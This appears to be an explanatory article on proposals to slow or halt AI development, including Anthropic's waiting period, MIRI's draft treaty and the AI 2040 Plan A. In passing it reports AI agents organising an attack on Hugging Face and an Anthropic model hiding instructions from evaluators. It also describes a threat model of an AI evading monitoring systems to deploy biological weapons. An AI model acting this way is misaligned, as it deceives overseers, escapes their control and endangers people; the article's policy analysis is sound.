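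| Effect of each new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 19 days | 83 days | 125 days |
| Twice as fast | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Ten times as fast | 76 days | 324 days | 486 days |
| No research at all during the wait | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

These totals apply only if each wait ends before the next begins. If a company finished a new model every month, 60-day waits would overlap and add less to the total.

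The AI Futures Project reaches similar numbers with a much more detailed model. Lifland reports that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain. In his model, the postponed training of Anthropic's next model adds only two or three days of delay because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect.

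Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To gain one year from 14-day waits, Anthropic would need 26 generations of models even if all research stopped during each wait, and 52 if each new model doubled the speed of research. By that standard, the critics are right that the wait is far too short. A 90-day wait would come closer, gaining about nine months over six generations in the doubling case. Amodei calls the 14 days only a "first small step", and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique before it matters more.

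A fixed wait would also have more effect if progress became extremely fast. If a generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens it by at most 16%. If AI shortens a generation to 14 days, the same wait could nearly double it. Waiting periods are therefore better suited to guarding against a sudden explosion in AI research than to slowing research at its present speed.

If Anthropic waits alone, its competitors don't slow down, and one of them might reach the dangerous stage first. Amodei therefore wants a law to impose the longer wait on everyone. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. His argument is strongest if Anthropic is well ahead, because its next model is then the most likely source of danger. If several companies are level, waiting alone gives the world much less extra time, although it could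 still set an example.

The AI Futures Project doubts that even a national slowdown would be enough, because its forecasters think safety will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

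The main proposals differ as follows:

| Proposal | What it restricts | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing further; it was to start at once | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies refused | The end of the agreed period |
| Anthropic's wait | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic finishes training the model | 14 days | Anthropic | The calendar |
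| Amodei's suggested law | The same, at every frontier company | A company trains a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency | The calendar, unless the agency extends the wait |
| OpenAI's common limits | Development beyond a set level of capability | A model reaches the limit | No fixed time | Not specified | Better ways to understand and monitor AI |
| AI Futures Project's pause | AI research and development | Nothing further; it would start as soon as possible | No fixed time | Governments | Safe methods that experts trust, or the failure of talks with China |

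OpenAI's limits and the AI Futures Project's pause have the most demanding conditions for ending a slowdown, because time alone isn't enough to end either one. They also require the most trust in whoever decides that the conditions are met. A waiting period is much easier to check, since an evaluator inside the company only has to find out when the company finished training a model and what it then used the model for.

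### What governments have done

No government has yet adopted a speed limit for AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, provides for four layers of oversight, but it is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both the accord and the hotline could make a later slowdown easier to verify.

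Britain is seeking a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and said that humans must always keep control of it. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these is a limit on speed, though a strict rule on human oversight could rule out what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law on AI.

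### What the public wants

Polls in the United States have found large majorities in favor of caution since a pause was first proposed. In April 2023, YouGov told American adults that technology leaders had signed the open letter because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent said yes. The question included the signatories' reason for a pause but no reason against one, which probably raised support.

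In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or prioritize the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Among respondents, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question at least included a tradeoff, but some respondents may have cared more about the security of their personal data than about the pace of AI.

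The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines the two views, so it doesn't show how many people would support a permanent ban. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

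All three polls were taken before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. None of them asked whether people would give up anything specific, such as an earlier cure for a disease or part of their country's lead over China. Someone who told Gallup that safety rules should come before speed could consistently support a 14-day wait, a 90-day wait or a pause of many years.

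## What would halting superintelligence involve?

The doomers' argument implies that waiting periods and speed limits are inadequate, because extra time helps only if researchers learn to build superintelligence safely in that time. If they need another twenty years, and a slower pace moves the first superintelligence from 2028 to 2031, then on the doomers' view the delay would only postpone everyone's death by three years. A halt has no fixed end, so it can last as long as the research takes.

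In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI present a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The researchers think a five-year pause might lower the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly, since an early system might be too weak to solve the problem and a stronger one too dangerous to trust.

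### A ceiling on training

Article I commits each country not to build superintelligence or let anyone on its territory build it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be able to do that, so Article IV limits the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on a chip.

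- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone could train a model without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody could train a model, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. Many of these were trained with more compute than the new ceiling allows, and their developers have published some of them for anyone to download, so the treaty can't take them out of use and can only limit how much people improve them.

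Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Running continuously, they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore let people keep up to sixteen such chips without monitoring. A hobbyist with a few gaming computers would be far below the limit, but a company with 100,000 chips could pass the upper limit in a few hours.

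| H100 chips in one cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

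The ceiling is very low by industry standards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty would allow new models less than a tenth of the computation that the 2023 open letter would have allowed. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount.

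### Finding the chips

Article V would require every cluster of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move to shared sites and their owners would use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to register everything, although the drafters' timetable in the table allows two years for the smallest clusters.

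Article VI would track new chips from the factory. Few companies can make these chips, which makes tracking them easier. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover.

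Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Under Article VII, they could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of an operator's declared work. They could also replace the cables between chips with slower ones, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors couldn't establish what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

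A government would probably struggle to hide a large data centre. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so inspectors would also need sales records, interviews with technicians and informers. The treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

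A single missed site could matter, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the ceiling in just over a day, although a training run a thousand times larger would take it more than three years. The drafters left a more serious gap on purpose. To make the treaty acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, they allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, where a government would be most likely to put a secret project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) similarly finds workable ways to verify agreements about AI but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons.

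### Why the treaty also restricts research

A limit on computation becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now needs a thousand times the permitted computation would fall within the limit in a little over six years. After four years, sixteen H100 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was equivalent to about two years of progress.

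Article VIII bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, could continue.

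Article IX covers checking that researchers comply. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they work now and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so watching the most important people is feasible. Scher and colleagues point to American law on nuclear secrets, which classifies some information from the moment anyone thinks of it, and to a programme that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

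The research restrictions are still the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Thousands of people with a huge data centre would probably attract attention, but the drafters admit that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might not. The restrictions would slow such people down by cutting them off from funding, colleagues and published results, but couldn't guarantee that nobody would have the crucial idea.

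The draft treaty has also become dated, as Scher and colleagues foresaw. It lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people used it for as well as what they trained, which would be more invasive and might be impossible. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI was much closer to that point by autumn 2026. A government that adopted the draft unchanged in 2027 could ban researchers from improving AI while still letting them use a model that would help them do it in secret.

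### Enforcement against a nuclear power

Article III gives control of the treaty to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body under the council would run inspections and update the limits. Under Article X, a country that suspected cheating could request a short-notice inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of the council's decision. Article XI gives an accused country five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

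If countries have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows them to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the facility, but only after milder measures fail or in an emergency. They would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what they were doing and stop once the threat had gone. They couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. A country could leave the treaty after twelve months' notice under Article XV, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

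The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of a suspected site on its own soil, or a finding that it had cheated. Both would have inspectors at registered facilities, and each would spy on the other, as the treaty expects. But if either found a secret project in the other country, the formal procedure could fail and leave it with only the threat of acting alone.

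Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for such action: the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do, so an air strike on a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

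They answer that superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. They spell out the threat of force because they think clear consequences deter better than vague ones. This is persuasive for governments that believe the extinction argument. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would see a decisive advantage in building it first, and that is the government others would have to deter. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, left out of the draft, that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips remotely. That would be much safer than bombing if engineers could make it work, though it would cover only the chips that inspectors had found.

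### Could governments abuse these powers?

The treaty would give governments lists of chip owners, access to training data and a reason to track scientists as they change jobs. The drafters suggest in a footnote that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against scientists it disliked for other reasons.

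Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret, and that narrow legal powers and international supervision could limit abuse.

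The drafters' comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If the sceptics are right that it is many decades away, the world would accept the surveillance and the loss of useful AI for a long time without avoiding any disaster. Differing forecasts are therefore another reason why people who agree about liberty can disagree about a halt.

### When would the halt end?

The treaty has no expiry date. The technical body would test permitted models to see whether the limits needed changing, and countries would review the whole agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting it open, but they suggest several:

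- Researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious project under global monitoring is ready to do the work.

Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, is much shorter and asks for something similar. Its signatories, who soon numbered in the tens of thousands, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to put such a ban into practice. The main difference is that their conditions don't include public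 support, whereas under the statement the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists declared it safe. Neither text specifies how many scientists make a consensus, which could be bitterly disputed once companies had a great deal of money to gain from the answer.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their plan. Whether it does depends on whose lives count. About 62 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. If it would save all of them, and only people alive today matter, a halt that eliminated a 10% risk would be worthwhile for up to about thirteen years. After that, more people would have died waiting than the halt was expected to save. On the same assumptions, if the risk is 90%, as MIRI itself estimates, a twenty-year halt would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk only to 88%. Justifying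 a halt of many decades at a 10% risk therefore requires either concern for future generations or doubt that superintelligence would save so many people. Medical research with narrower AI, which the treaty permits, would reduce the number of deaths during a halt.

### Plan A, and what happens if talks fail

The AI Futures Project also wants an international deal, but one that lets AI keep improving. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A, its recommendation for governments, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want development to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

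The plan begins with a temporary halt to new training while both countries declare their chips and install monitoring equipment. Companies then resume training under a shared limit on capability, which the two governments raise together, and publish their research methods so nobody can gain a secret lead. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, and people allow superintelligence only when they are confident that the problem is solved. Kokotajlo says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this second pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

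Life would still change quickly under Plan A. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a dividend from AI.

The AI Futures Project uses the name "Plan S" for an indefinite halt like the one MIRI proposes, and its main objection is that treaties collapse. *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post explaining the scenario he helped to write, gives two examples. US-Russian nuclear arms agreements lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If a halt failed after twenty years, the race could start again in worse conditions. The AI Futures Project also estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the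 other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is long enough to protect a ten-year plan but perhaps not a fifty-year halt.

MIRI can reply that Plan A creates the dangerous systems it is meant to protect people from. It relies on guards and monitors to contain enormous numbers of AIs as clever as the best human scientists, before anyone knows how to align them. It also involves building many new data centres, which would make a race faster if the deal broke down. To address this, Plan A would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them, so that each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress, is among those who doubt that this would work.

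The choice between a halt and Plan A depends mostly on how stable the deal would be and whether more capable AI would help with safety. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people should prefer the halt if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety, and Plan A if they expect the deal to be fragile and think such AI would be both useful and safe to use. The two camps are fairly close in practice, because both plans begin by finding the chips and stopping new training. Lifland names both MIRI's treaty and Plan A as deals that the United States should try to negotiate.

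Kokotajlo's group gives governments only a 5–20% chance of adopting something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. Under Plan B, the group's fallback if talks with China fail, the United States would develop AI slowly and try to slow China down too. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises the effort to slow China as sabotage. That effort could buy some time, but it could also provoke retaliation, and both countries would still be heading for superintelligence. Someone who thinks there is no safe way to build superintelligence would expect Plan B only to delay disaster.

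Even a perfectly verifiable deal might fail over who benefits from it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by letting its companies catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reason. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. MIRI's treaty faces the same problem, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. The objection is weaker if both governments come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, but no inspection design can make them do so.

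### The campaign for a halt

Several groups outside research institutes are trying to create the political will these plans need. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, lobbies politicians and holds lawful protests for an international pause. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

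MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty all at once and suggests that the United States and China could start with a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested ways to verify compliance. The AI incident hotline they agreed to in 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but neither country has accepted any limit on training.

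### Amodei's objection

Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

The first objection is a strong reason for the United States not to stop alone. Scher and colleagues agree, and estimated in 2025 that if it did, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The objection is a much weaker reason to reject a treaty that also stops China, provided that inspectors can detect cheating. Amodei could reply that they can't do so reliably enough, and the gaps in the inspection of military sites and small research groups partly support this. On feasibility, he is right that no government is close to accepting a halt, but a serious accident could change that, and support from someone in his position would make acceptance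 more likely.

Amodei says that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He and MIRI therefore agree that a company should stop if no safe method exists. MIRI thinks that nobody has such a method and that the world must stop until somebody does, whereas Amodei expects researchers to find one if they have enough time to study each new generation of models before the next arrives.

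## Would slowing down make AI safer?

Amodei and MIRI disagree about how long to wait, but both assume that researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer. Without that work, delay could increase the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading AI company, separates the risk of running existing models, which recurs every month, from the risk of training stronger ones, whose behavior nobody can yet predict. The training risk depends on how far AI advances, not how fast. A slower company takes the same steps over more months, so it faces the monthly risk for longer without reducing the training risk. If the monthly risk were 1%, an extra year would carry a risk of about 11%, and safety research would have to remove at least that much for the delay to help.

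### What would people do with the time?

Most of the time gained by slowing down could go to alignment research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the AI they build next won't destroy humanity. AI systems may do most of the research, but they will need time too. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is impatient with people who admit that survival might require a slowdown and still rule one out. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" if survival does require one.

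Legislators and regulators also need time. Anthropic let in outside evaluators within three months of Amodei's September essay, but passing a law takes longer, and agreeing on a treaty that two rivals can verify takes even longer.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk to estimate how much safer slowing down could make AI. In the full-speed scenario, a company uses half its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. Going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control during that time. The risk falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts its original timetable, with any spare computing power still going to safety. Customers would get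 nothing for the first two years, and would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

These figures depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Suppose a regulator caps the risk at about 1% a month and lets the company finish at most a year late, so that a rival can't overtake it. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months of the company's entire computing power, or about 17 months in total, and the company has 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 30 months and no policy can meet both limits.

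The models of 2026 give researchers plenty to study. Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and three outside researchers needed only six days at OpenAI to describe how its agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face. But finding faults is easier than fixing them, and nobody knows whether a fix that works on today's agents would work on a superintelligence.

### Was 2023 too early?

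Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. They couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking.

The best reply is that people could have done other work besides alignment research. Governments could have written laws, trained inspectors and worked out how to track chips, none of which requires a capable model to study. This work also gets harder with time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI, warns that governments may one day want to restrain AI and find that they can't. By then chips may have spread too widely, better algorithms may have made each chip more useful, or someone may have released a catastrophically dangerous model.

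The weak models had some value for alignment research too. In January 2024, only ten months after the pause letter, Anthropic published its experiment with a model that hid secret instructions from evaluators.

Amodei's argument would also justify putting off a pause now, since researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. It leads to a late pause like the one in Bostrom's models, but nobody knows in advance when an AI model will be strong enough to do serious harm.

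Amodei could answer that companies and voters will tolerate only so much delay, so using it up when it is least useful would be a mistake. That is a good reason to prefer a pause in 2026 to one in 2023 if only one is possible. He is probably right about alignment research, but he treats it as almost the only use for the time a pause would provide. If governments had started building ways to inspect AI companies in 2023, they would find it much easier to slow those companies in 2026.

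### Would progress jump after a pause?

A capability overhang is progress that developers could make quickly but haven't yet made, for example because a rule stops them from training models on chips they already own. When the rule ends, they might make several years' progress in a few months. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the danger that powerful AI would come later but people would have less time to deal with it once it started to arrive.

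Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. In it, a company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling that power doubles the speed of research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses a similar model, assumes that computing power keeps growing at this rate whether or not the company pauses. A company that resumed its usual work after a year's pause would therefore do research twice as fast as before. It would then take about 11 months, instead of 18, to reach AI that outdoes the best experts. The pause would delay that AI by only five months, and people would have seven fewer months to deal with the models developed along the way.

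The company could avoid the jump by using less of its computing power for capability research when it resumes. Gan calculates that after a year's pause, one eighth of its computing power would do the work that half did before. The company could then follow its original timetable one year late and use the remaining computing power for safety and customers. But someone would have to make it do so when its rivals were also free to race. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint should continue at each new level of capability instead of being a single pause.

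Algorithmic progress is harder to control than computing power, so MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms keep improving at recent rates, a rogue developer with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that had stopped could catch up in a little over two years. A developer with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress because fewer people would be running experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

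The growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms are well documented, but the jump after a pause is a prediction, because no leading company has stopped for anything like a year and then started again. People have argued about it for a long time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes Paul Christiano's warning against holding back one useful technique, training models with human feedback. He thought holding it back would make people underestimate AI for longer, and that slower progress at first would mean faster progress later. Conjecture answered that progress builds on itself, so even a small early speed-up could bring a lethal system much closer. They disagree about how much of a delay lasts, which in the example of a year's pause is five of the twelve months.

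Some people fear the opposite, that investment would collapse and AI development would never restart. Accelerationists point to nuclear power. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen complains that President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000 and the country didn't build them. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares people with this worry to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She thinks there is little risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time.

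Nuclear power shows that a technology can stall for decades in one country. But France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and AI companies would have a strong commercial reason to start again. The two fears also conflict, because if investment collapsed, companies would stop buying chips and the overhang would be much smaller.

A long wait also leaves people exposed to other existential risks. Carlsmith puts these at roughly 0.1% a year in total, and expects that at least the first few years of delay would easily lower the risk from AI by more than that.

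### Who gets ahead if careful developers slow down?

Slowing down could backfire if only the most careful company does it, because a less careful one may then build the first dangerous AI. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this warning in June.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that competition affects safety even if the rivals aren't especially reckless. Monitoring a model in training and delaying it when something looks wrong are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, and the closer competition would lead all of them to take more risks. Mechanize, the company Barnett and his colleagues founded, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

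A developer can slow down without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith calls using up this time "burning a lead". Gan uses AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A single company's lead is much shorter. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to do alignment research. CA23 expects the company's lead to be less than a month by then. These figures are informed guesses, but all are shorter than the many years of safety research that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary.

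The objection is more serious when the rival is an authoritarian state. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A democracy that regulates its companies while China doesn't could lose its lead, and the winner might use AI to dominate the world permanently. Even a joint pause could help China if the two countries had to share research secrets before approving new models.

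Still, like Amodei's objection to a halt, this is mainly an argument against an American pause that China doesn't join. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that both countries stop, and an opponent keeps asking what happens when China races ahead.

Racing may not make the United States safer either. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that hostile states might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, even if it could never give America the dominance they feared. A larger American lead might give them more reason to act before it was too late.

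*AI pause will likely backfire* also objects to a global pause. It argues that governments probably couldn't establish one that worked, and that the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. MIRI's treaty drafters admit that governments could abuse these enforcement powers. The risk of abuse is serious if a halt lasts several decades, but much smaller if evaluators only check for a year or two that a few companies have stopped training.

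### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists think delaying AI would cause deaths. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He also believes more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates.

The last point supports a strong argument that speed makes people safer. Engineers made aircraft safe by flying them and studying the crashes, and they could not have done all of that work in advance. To protect their networks, companies need AI at least as good as the attackers'. If many companies and countries have powerful AI, each can guard against the others, whereas a pause lets a few officials decide who may build it. Rules that governments adopt in a panic can also last long after it ends. On this view, slowing AI would mean giving up benefits that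 are certain, and the best available defences, to avoid a disaster that may never come.

Decker made a more cautious version of this case in November 2026. He accepts that AI is risky, but sees "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years. The threat he takes most seriously is an AI that behaves like a cancer. It would have to evade the AI systems monitoring it for long enough to use biological weapons, or to convince governments that they were under nuclear attack. If he is right about the timing, stopping now would use up a lead that careful companies will need later.

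MIRI's point about the "first critical try" applies here too, because people can learn only from mistakes they survive. In Decker's own example, they might not survive. An AI with a biological weapon wouldn't have to defeat all the AI systems guarding against it if it acted before they could stop it. The argument for learning from mistakes is therefore strongest for the AI of the next year or two and for uses such as medical research, and weakest for superintelligence.

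Some accelerationists may come to favour a slower pace because it could mean less delay overall. Rao (2026) sums up the idea in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A disaster that turned the public against AI could delay it for much longer than a few waiting periods would.

### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

In autumn 2026, people who broadly agreed about the danger of AI argued over whether a company should stop even if its rivals carried on. Scott Alexander opposed stopping unilaterally in a post called "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He uses the term for three demands: that safety-minded companies stop whatever their competitors do; that their employees resign, including those who work on alignment; and that a country that takes the danger seriously restrict AI even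 if others, such as China, race on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument against SURA before attacking it. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives would then depend on what he calls Plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment reach dangerous AI first and make it safe. Plan C would fail if those companies had stopped and their safety researchers had resigned. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of assumptions, such as that alignment is close to hopeless during a race or that taking part in the race is simply wrong.

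Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may fail and people should prepare for that. He isn't sure, but he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even then, because public resignations raise the alarm and the efforts support each other. Jacob Coxon's resignation is weak evidence for this, since Amodei called for a slower pace a few days later but gave other reasons.

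Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, then resume if others don't follow. In the meantime, its staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. This answers Alexander's worry about Plan C fairly well, because the company keeps its researchers and can start competing again.

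To keep a promise to pause conditionally, managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really slowed down, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. Irving doesn't claim that companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than a simple stop.

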